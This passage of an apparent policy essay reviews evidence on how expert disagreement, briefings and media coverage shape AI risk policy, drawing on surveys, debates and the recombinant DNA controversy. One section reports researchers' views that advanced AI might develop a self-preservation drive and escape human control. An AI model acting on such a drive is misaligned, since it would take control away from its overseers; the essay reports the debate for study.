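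Of the invited mayors, 37.9 per cent attended the session. The researchers surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later and asked whether their municipalities were sending the letters. In the group without invitations, 32 per cent were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Given the attendance rate, this implies that an invitation raised it by roughly four points on average.

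The Brazilian study measured what governments did more than a year later, which is a much stronger test than counting clicks. It also found that the beliefs of the mayors' tax officials had changed, so the information had spread beyond the people who attended the session. But the reminder letters were cheap and simple, and mayors could adopt them largely on their own authority. A law requiring AI companies to test their models needs a legislative majority and faces well-funded opponents. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that the session may have worked by telling mayors that reminder letters existed, or that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well.

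In a separate experiment on how research changes officials' beliefs, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores. The officials were given lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could spend some of them to learn the result of an actual study. On average, they were willing to spend the equivalent of about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and moved further if the study was large. About a quarter didn't change their estimates at all. The researchers found little sign that officials interpreted the evidence to fit their existing beliefs.

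This is encouraging for experts who hope to persuade officials, but each official saw the result of only one study, and nobody present disputed it. Officials who hear AI researchers contradict one another have a much harder problem.

Adam Zelizer applied the method to real bills. He told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that while working for a caucus in a southern state legislature he prepared briefings on 16 bills, briefed about 75 legislators and randomised which information they received. The briefings made legislators more likely to co-sponsor the bills, which is a public commitment, unlike a click. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) also examined how legislators take cues from one another and learn in group discussions. A briefing can therefore influence legislators who did not attend, if they take cues from better-informed colleagues. The briefings had their effect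 without press coverage, although the legislators had reason to trust someone who worked for their colleagues.

Campaigners about AI risk use direct briefings too. ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, meets members of the British parliament and publicises the support it receives from them. Its accounts of these meetings are an advocacy group's reports on its own work, and they have no control group. Lawmakers who accept an invitation may already be worried about AI, and those who sign a statement afterwards might have signed it without a briefing. A signature is stronger evidence of uptake than attendance at a meeting because it records a stated position, but it does not show what persuaded the lawmaker.

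### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships across the United States in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, asking both groups the same questions. Because ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, they allow a rough comparison of officials' views before and after AI became a prominent public issue.

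| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| The same, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| The same, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall impact until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall impact until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

These are large changes for a single year. A change in the sample's party makeup can't explain the rise in support for regulation, because the 2023 sample contained a slightly larger share of Republicans, who were less likely to favour it. The two waves were separate random samples, so they show how opinion among officials shifted but not which individuals changed their minds.

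The change is much harder to attribute to expert debate. Between the surveys, officials could try ChatGPT themselves, OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, and prominent researchers warned about AI in open letters. Any of these could have made an official more worried, and the press covered all of them at once. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences in the same period. A survey that asked officials whether they had heard of particular warnings, or one conducted between the release of ChatGPT and the open letters, could have helped separate these influences.

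Across both years, 83 per cent of the officials expected AI to increase surveillance and 69 per cent expected more misinformation. Eighty per cent favoured stricter data privacy rules, and 72 per cent favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. An official who supports regulation because they are worried about surveillance does not necessarily accept the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

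Fifty-seven per cent of the local officials thought their government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half did not feel well enough informed to make them. Their support for regulation was therefore a stated position that would have no consequences for most of them. Local officials can still affect state law, and Hatz and colleagues give the example of Seattle, whose AI guidelines influenced Washington State.

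The gap between opinions and decisions also appeared at higher levels of government. Hatz and colleagues cite counts showing that AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, but only 14 became law that year. Many of the new state laws dealt with specific uses of AI, such as deepfakes in political advertising or the government's own systems.

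### How AI becomes a partisan issue

Greater attention could also make AI policy harder to agree on if it becomes a partisan issue. Jacobson and colleagues published their survey of 129 state legislators in January 2026, but the legislators answered it between December 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The response rate was about 2 per cent, so the survey may overrepresent legislators who were already interested in AI. The sample also had a somewhat higher share of Republicans than the legislatures did.

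At that time, Democrats and Republicans agreed on much. Sixty-five per cent of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked whether to stress the benefits of innovation or its social and ethical risks, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans chose the risks.

Democrats and Republicans agreed less on what to do. Two-thirds of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. The parties also disagreed about uses of AI related to older political disputes. Fifty-one per cent of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans.

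Jacobson and colleagues then traced four debates over state laws to see when such differences mattered. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican legislator proposed a law on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the supporters talked about transparency instead and dropped a requirement to show that the software was unbiased. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the amended bill unanimously. The bail insurance industry had also helped draft the bill, because the software threatened its business.

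In 2019, Illinois legislators of both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires, and a small group of Republicans voted against it. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but it connected AI with a subject the parties already disagreed about.

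Jacobson and colleagues compared two Colorado bills. A 2021 bill on discrimination by AI in insurance pricing set insurance and business groups against civil rights and consumer organisations. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing, while only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans voted for it, including some who had strongly opposed the insurance bill.

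The academics may have helped, since legislators of both parties ranked academic researchers second among seven groups they would listen to on ethical questions about AI. But the insurance bill also faced a well-organised industry, while the companies that sell facial recognition had little experience of lobbying and their customers were divided. The six academics in Colorado were also all on the same side. If three of them had contradicted the other three at a hearing, that might have given Republicans a reason to vote no.

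Experts may also have their best chance to be heard before an issue becomes familiar. In the working paper *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, Dye examined witnesses at congressional hearings from 1969 to 2021 and found that academics made up a smaller share as an issue matured. Dye argues that this is because academics study problems before anyone in politics asks about them, while organisations that want to influence policy wait until an issue matters politically. The number of academics testifying may not fall, because a popular subject may have more hearings and more witnesses of every kind. But publicity that brings an expert to a committee's attention can also bring lobbyists and party activists.

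Jacobson and colleagues did not measure publicity, so its effect on partisanship over AI is uncertain. The Illinois amendment divided legislators in 2021, when the public paid far less attention to AI, which suggests that a proposal's content can be enough to divide them. The researchers believe that agreement became harder as AI merged with issues already associated with particular parties, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators moved from notice and consent requirements to stricter rules. A visible debate could speed up all three changes by making it clearer who would gain and lose. However, the researchers found that agreement was easier when AI seemed to create a new problem than when it worsened an old one. Loss of control over AI is a new problem, but compulsory safety tests are the kind of formal regulation that many Republican legislators disliked.

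In the surveys of local officials, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether the government should regulate AI fell from 32 percentage points in 2022 to 16 in 2023, while public interest in AI grew enormously. This doesn't fit the idea that attention immediately divides the parties. Democrats remained more supportive of most specific policies, so the gap may have narrowed more because both parties were worried than because they agreed on what to do. The narrowing may also not have lasted, since Jacobson and colleagues cite more recent polls in which the public's views on AI governance divided further along party lines.

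## How audiences react when experts disagree

People who follow the public debate about AI risk hear one prominent scientist describe a danger and another dismiss it, and most can't check either claim. They may side with one of the experts, or conclude that nobody knows and the government should wait.

### Dissent and false balance in the climate debate

*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment that gave 1,000 Americans different accounts of how far scientists agreed on an environmental problem. Even a small sceptical minority made respondents doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. The effect did not depend on respondents' social or economic background.

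Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume nearly all scientists agree unless they hear otherwise. Telling people that a large majority of experts are worried could therefore reduce support, because it reveals that some experts are not. On this account, a growing consensus doesn't help build support until almost no sceptics speak out.

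This result may not apply fully to AI. Many people assume that scientists agree about pollution, so a dissenter contradicts what they already believe. People who have never heard that any scientist fears human extinction from AI probably don't assume agreement on it, so a debate could introduce them to the fear and to doubts about it at the same time.

Newspapers can also make a small minority look large. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) analysed 636 of the 3,543 news articles on global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that addressed whether humans were contributing to the warming, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural variation explained everything. Another 35 per cent presented both sides but emphasised the human contribution, which was closest to the scientific consensus of the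 time.

In 1988 and 1989 most of the coverage emphasised human causes of global warming, but from 1990 it mostly presented two equal sides. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute this change to the growing politicisation of the issue and to a small group of sceptics who had become well known. They also cite research finding that government officials overtook scientists as the most quoted sources in 1989 and 1990. This fits the indexing hypothesis, since the press began to report a two-sided dispute as politicians became more involved in it.

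Interested parties also produced some of the visible dissent. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a leaked 1998 proposal by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations. The plan had a $600,000 media budget, and one measure of its success was to be the share of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

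*Balance as bias* examined newspaper coverage but did not measure readers' beliefs. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), a critical response, points out that surveys had repeatedly found that Americans strongly accepted the scientific consensus, despite years of balanced articles. However, Millner and Ollivier (2015) report that the share of Americans who thought the climate had been warming fell from 78 per cent in July 2006 to 57 per cent in October 2009, although the science had not changed comparably. The drop came after the period Boykoff and Boykoff studied, so their data can't explain it.

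Boykoff and Boykoff also counted balance as bias when articles discussed remedies. They found that 78 per cent of those articles gave similar attention to cautious and urgent measures, or to voluntary and compulsory ones. This part of their argument is weaker because, although scientists can establish what causes warming, how quickly to cut emissions also depends on costs and what people value. An even-handed article about that choice isn't necessarily misleading.

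### What divides AI experts

Expert opinion on existential risk from AI is spread out, not lopsided as the charge of false balance assumes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5 per cent, and a minority of very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Among well-known researchers, Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of catastrophe at 99 per cent and Yann LeCun has put it below 1 per cent.

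Media coverage can distort expert debate about AI risk. A programme that pairs a guest who expects extinction with one who considers it impossible gives equal time to the two extremes and leaves out a researcher who puts the chance at 5 per cent. That researcher could reasonably answer yes or no when asked whether AI threatens human survival, since some people would consider a 5 per cent chance of extinction intolerable.

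Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these differences. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control because it would develop a drive to preserve itself.

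Thirty-five per cent of respondents agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, while 51 per cent expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation. Professional groups also differed on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale where 5 meant strong agreement that they are, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. There were about ten safety researchers at most, so their average is imprecise.

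The clusters' views overlapped on some questions. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, a position that a televised debate has no obvious way to represent.

Many respondents also didn't know the arguments they were rejecting. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among respondents who didn't know much about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 41 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 15 per cent of those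 who did.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises. The survey can't establish this, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and people who find the premises implausible may stop reading early. The correlations were also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated.

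Field tested whether reading changes experts' minds by randomly assigning respondents one of four texts: a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, a near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per text, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the result holds, publicity is unlikely to settle the dispute among experts quickly, and politicians will keep hearing both sides.

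### The Munk Debate of June 2023

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian debate series, asked an audience in Toronto to vote on the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The event sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, argued for the resolution with the physicist Max Tegmark of MIT. LeCun, then at Meta, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it.

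Von Wendt (2023) summarised the arguments in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. LeCun and Mitchell rejected the resolution for different reasons. LeCun accepted that AI could surpass human intelligence, though important elements were still missing, but believed that its developers would keep it docile. Mitchell expected AI to remain below the human level for a long time and called the fears ungrounded speculation. Bengio said he had once thought superhuman AI was far off but changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4.

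Before the Munk debate on whether AI poses an existential threat, 67 per cent of the audience supported the resolution that it does and 33 per cent opposed it. Ninety-two per cent said they were willing to change their minds. After the debate, the organisers announced a result of 61 to 39, which they later corrected to 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the resolution, because the side that gains votes wins, even though nearly two-thirds of voters still supported the resolution.

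Even the direction of the swing is uncertain. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. It is unclear how many replied. With 500 replies, chance alone could easily have moved the result by 4 points in either direction. People who felt strongly may also have been more likely to reply.

Munk Debates (2023) publicised a news report with the claim that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinion, but the totals show just a net swing of 3 points. The swing would have been the same if 20 per cent had switched from yes to no and 17 per cent from no to yes, with more than a third of the audience changing sides. To know how many people changed their opinion, the organisers would have needed to link each person's two votes.

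People who buy a ticket to a debate about AI and human survival are probably more interested in the subject than their neighbours, so the 67 per cent is a poor guide to what Canadians thought. Their votes can still show whether a debate changes attendees' minds, provided the same people vote both times. Some policymakers and their staff may be more like these attendees than like the average voter. Because of the failed vote, however, the Munk Debate offers only weak evidence that the exchange left opinion roughly unchanged.

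The debate also left viewers with different impressions of who had argued better. Von Wendt, who said he was heavily biased towards taking existential risk seriously, thought Bengio and Tegmark had far stronger arguments but that their opponents came across as quite convincing. He speculated that Mitchell's complete dismissal had made LeCun look like the moderate on the stage. A reader replied that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but that those two had only told him things he already believed, so he had moved towards Bengio's position. These two reactions may not represent the rest of the audience, but they show why a vote is a poor record of what viewers learned.

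### A talk at Harvard in March 2026

Kestin and Soares linked individual answers in their study of a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument, from a book he co-wrote, that sufficiently advanced AI would cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. One was that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

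About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered anonymous surveys before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

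The table shows how the changes varied with what people said they had already heard about the subject. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

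The 60 per cent among newcomers is nine people. The downward shift among self-described experts comes from two people out of ten, which could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares call this result tentative and suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments. It is equally possible that the experts had already heard Soares's case, so only the objections could change their views.

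The study had no control group. A comparison group could have answered the surveys before and after an unrelated talk, or a debate between Soares and a sceptic of similar standing. Without one, any change in concern could have come from the arguments, from spending an hour in a room with people who mostly share a view, or from answering the same question twice. Some people may have reported more concern because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear, although the survey's anonymity should have reduced this pressure. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who were unimpressed may have been more likely to leave early or skip the second.

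People also rated their prior familiarity only after the event. Someone surprised by the talk might have decided in hindsight that they had known little, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and the rest. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The newcomers' change could still have been real, since none of the 15 moved the other way, but it may not have lasted beyond the evening.

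The audience was already far more worried than most AI researchers. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed with the 2023 public statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of US voters in a 2023 poll. After he spoke, 96 per cent agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

Opinion moved towards the lone advocate at Harvard, who faced a moderator raising objections, but barely moved in Toronto, where two advocates faced two opponents. This difference is consistent with experts losing much of their influence when a peer contradicts them. But the events took place almost three years apart, in different cities, and measured different things, so comparing them is not a real test of that explanation.

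### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Mitchell also objected in Toronto that focusing on extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Many critics share this view. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Kayser-Bril (2026) gives a stronger version of the objection in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that examines automated decision-making, and argues that AI executives deliberately emphasised future dangers to make current ones look small and to present themselves as the only people able to control the technology. His evidence is that US and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 discussed documented risks without mentioning societal collapse, but by September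 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction warning. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

This sequence doesn't prove cause and effect. ChatGPT appeared between the earlier documents and von der Leyen's speech and could have changed what officials worried about. She could also have wanted a weaker law to help European companies compete. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that the executives saw the power of the extinction story and used it than that they secretly agreed on a plan.

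A narrower, testable form of the objection is that extinction stories distract the public from AI's present harms. If they do, people who read them should become less worried about those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, run between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the result.

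Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. The table compares those who read about existential risks with the control group. An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
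| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it occurs (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about anything else. In the first experiment, concern about AI's ability to cause immediate harm also rose.

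The only result that favours the distraction objection comes from the second experiment, in which readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably describe the findings on immediate harm as mixed and report no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

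In the third experiment, all groups, including those who had read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who come from campaign and policy organisations, argue from similar evidence that messages about extinction have failed to produce sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. They say concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners who focus on these topics may attract more supporters, but those supporters may want laws on employment or chatbots and have little interest in controlling advanced AI.

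The experiments provide little evidence on the stronger objection, that time policymakers spend on one AI risk leaves less for others. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, and they could rate every danger as serious. But if a parliamentary committee spends its only free afternoon of the month on extinction, it can't hold a hearing on discrimination that month, even if every member still cares about both.

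### From the public to policy elites

Some policymakers have taken a position on the distraction objection. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes how a British House of Lords committee concluded that fears about human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee added that catastrophic risks were less likely but could not be ruled out. After hearing the dispute, it chose an order of priorities, which the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not have to do.

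None of the experiments above recruited legislators or officials as a group. A minister can ask an adviser to explain why Bengio and LeCun disagree, while a voter usually sees only the exchange. But many politicians know little about AI, and they might respond to a persuasive speaker much as the newcomers at Harvard did.

Public reactions to expert disagreement could influence politicians even when the disagreement doesn't change their own views. Millner and Ollivier argue that politicians are unlikely to be able to support environmental policies that conflict with the beliefs of most voters. Similarly, if a visible dispute makes voters doubt that AI is dangerous, a legislator who finds the warnings convincing might still be unable to support some policies. This effect should be weaker on issues that few people vote on, which may include technical rules for testing AI models.

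Researchers could test the direct effect of expert disagreement on legislators by adapting the experiment in which Schiff and Schiff emailed state legislators. Some offices would receive a warning from one AI scientist, and others the same warning with a dissenting reply from a scientist of equal standing. Comparing how often each group clicked links in the emails would show whether disagreement attracts or discourages attention. Finding out whether it also changes votes would take much longer, and by then both groups would probably have seen the same dispute in the news.

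## Two earlier technologies: recombinant DNA and nanotechnology

Scientists argued in public about whether recombinant DNA and nanotechnology could cause a catastrophe, which makes both useful comparisons for AI. In the 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared they would create new diseases. The debate led to rules that laboratories had to follow. From the 1980s, engineers and chemists argued over whether anyone could build microscopic machines that copied themselves without limit. Congress later passed a law to fund nanotechnology research and have the danger studied.

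### The biologists' call for a halt

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different sources. Concern about it began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing in 1971. He planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A student of Berg's described the plan at a workshop, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work in the autumn, while the dispute was still contained within the profession. Fredrickson is a well-informed witness but not a neutral one, because he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major US funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981 and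 established its rules on recombinant DNA.

The technique soon became much easier because researchers found in 1972 that a certain enzyme cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. Participants at a scientific meeting in June 1973 heard about this work and agreed to write to the National Academy of Sciences, asking it to study the hazards. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that they strongly supported sending the letter but were divided over making it public, with only a slim majority in favor of publishing it in the journal *Science*.

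The Academy asked Berg to lead a small committee, which announced its recommendations at a press conference in July 1974. The committee asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The committee also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

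This public warning included a proposal that could be adopted without a new law. Peterson notes that headlines such as "Scientists urge ban on Genetic Research" aroused public interest in the United States. A company that sold the cutting enzymes enclosed a notice that it supplied them on the understanding that the buyer would not use them for the deferred experiments.

Britain's Medical Research Council essentially banned the same experiments. Publicity about the American letter may have been one reason, but another may have been the escape of smallpox from a London laboratory in March 1973, which killed two people. According to Fredrickson, the French government's research agency imposed a similar halt through its review of grants. In both countries, the scientists' request took effect through bodies that already funded research.

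### Asilomar with reporters in the room

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Peterson counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The journalists, who came from outlets such as the *New York Times*, *Nature* and *Rolling Stone*, agreed not to file stories until the conference ended. They could record the sessions to help them write, but not broadcast the tapes.

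They heard the scientists disagree. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now called for an end to the halt. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning geneticist, worried that strict recommendations would harden into legislation. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, wrote a minority report asking for more caution than most of his working group wanted.

Two ideas helped participants reach agreement. Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and setting precautions to match. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner promoted "biological containment", which meant designing bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. People who disagreed about how dangerous the research was could accept the same rules, because the rules would be light for most experiments and strict for a few.

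On the last morning the participants approved a provisional statement by a show of hands, with only four or five against. They agreed less than the vote suggests. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who thought the conference had too few people experienced with dangerous germs, told Fredrickson that he voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

The next day the NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as binding interim rules for federally supported laboratories. News reports from the conference can hardly have caused the decision, because the journalists had only just become free to publish.

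But the prospect of publicity may have influenced what the scientists agreed to. On the evening before the vote, the lawyers warned them that courts and government agencies would want a say in their work, and one suggested that even the secretary of labor might have final authority over the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show the world that they could finish what they had begun. Peterson describes participants who feared that governments would ban the research if scientists did not seem to take the hazards seriously. The scientists were responding to a public reaction they expected, much as some politicians act on the influence they presume the news has.

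The NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1 for the safest experiments to P4 for the most dangerous, and required weakened strains of bacteria. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* notes that all three of the 1974 committee's recommendations were carried out. The guidelines had force only through federal grants, which universities depended on, so they did not bind private companies.

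### A newspaper story in Cambridge

Public attention had a more visible effect in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes how Harvard advertised the required public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper in February 1976, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came. Several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory on safety grounds, and some worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to observe the university's internal debate.

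On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a local weekly, ran a cover story titled "Biohazards at Harvard". The story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, after one of his secretaries noticed it. Vellucci, who knew little about molecular biology, then convened public hearings. This is close to the simplest kind of media influence, in which a politician learns something new from a story and acts on it.

Vellucci also had reasons to act that predated the newspaper article. He had quarrelled with Harvard for years, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve a parking problem. He strongly suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work in Cambridge. The council might have taken up the laboratory even without the article, since Ackermann already knew about the dispute. *Current Opinion*, an account written at the time by Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that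 had campaigned on the issue, attributes the hearings to both the debate over Harvard's plans and the newspaper story.

*A Controversy On Tape* points out that the first hearing took place on 23 June, the day the NIH published its guidelines. Residents could therefore hear scientists disagree about the research just as the government was presenting its solution. The speakers included Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biologist who defended the research, and two critics, the biologists Ruth Hubbard and Jonathan King. Watson and Berg, who feared a complete ban, wrote to Vellucci.

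After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a moratorium. Science for the People reported that the moratorium lasted three months and covered only P3 and P4 experiments, but Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the council later extended it by four months.

The council also appointed a board of residents to assess the risk. Its nine members included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote a history of the controversy. They questioned experts on both sides for about five months. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under stricter conditions than the NIH required. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci proposed a complete ban instead, but the council rejected it and adopted the board's recommendations.

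The ordinance adopted by the Cambridge City Council prohibited P4 research, created a city committee to oversee the laboratories' own safety committees, and added duties of its own, such as requiring each institution to prepare a manual of its procedures. David Baltimore, a Nobel prizewinner at MIT who had helped organise Asilomar, complained to the university's provost that Cambridge prohibited research he wanted to do, even though the NIH's rules allowed it.

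His complaint is some of the best evidence in this case that wider attention made a difference. Scientists elsewhere in the country worked under the same federal guidelines, but those in Cambridge faced an additional law after a public dispute. It is impossible to say how much the newspaper, the critics on Harvard's staff, and Vellucci each contributed to that difference.

Enforcement was weaker, and the attention that had produced the law evidently did not ensure that anyone maintained it. By the spring of 1979 the city's committee had lost too many members to function, and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules. The mistake was discovered in 1980, when Biogen, a new biotechnology company, asked about opening a laboratory.

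Biogen then helped the city revive and revise the ordinance. It accepted inspections and fees but opposed a full permit review every year, which could have shut down a site after the company had spent millions of dollars on it. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried to open a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, which had no such rules. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and the city refused a permit. Scheffler argues that companies came to value local regulation because it made public opposition more predictable. By his count, 90 communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA by 2024. Most adopted them in response to commercial uses that the NIH guidelines did not cover.

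### The bills that Congress did not pass

Senator Edward Kennedy thought the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy and complained that "they were making it in private". His 1975 bill to create a commission on new biomedical science passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House of Representatives (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017, *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*).

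Interest grew after the NIH published its guidelines. Spivak and colleagues count 14 different bills on recombinant DNA from then until the end of 1978. Some would have created study commissions, while others would have required licences and punished violations with fines or prison. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to regulation, describes a Kennedy bill that would have allowed laboratory inspections and fines on scientists of up to $10,000 a day.

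The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described near-consensus that federal legislation would eventually control recombinant DNA research, and listed the main questions as how strict the legislation would be and how closely Congress would oversee the research itself. However, none of the bills became law.

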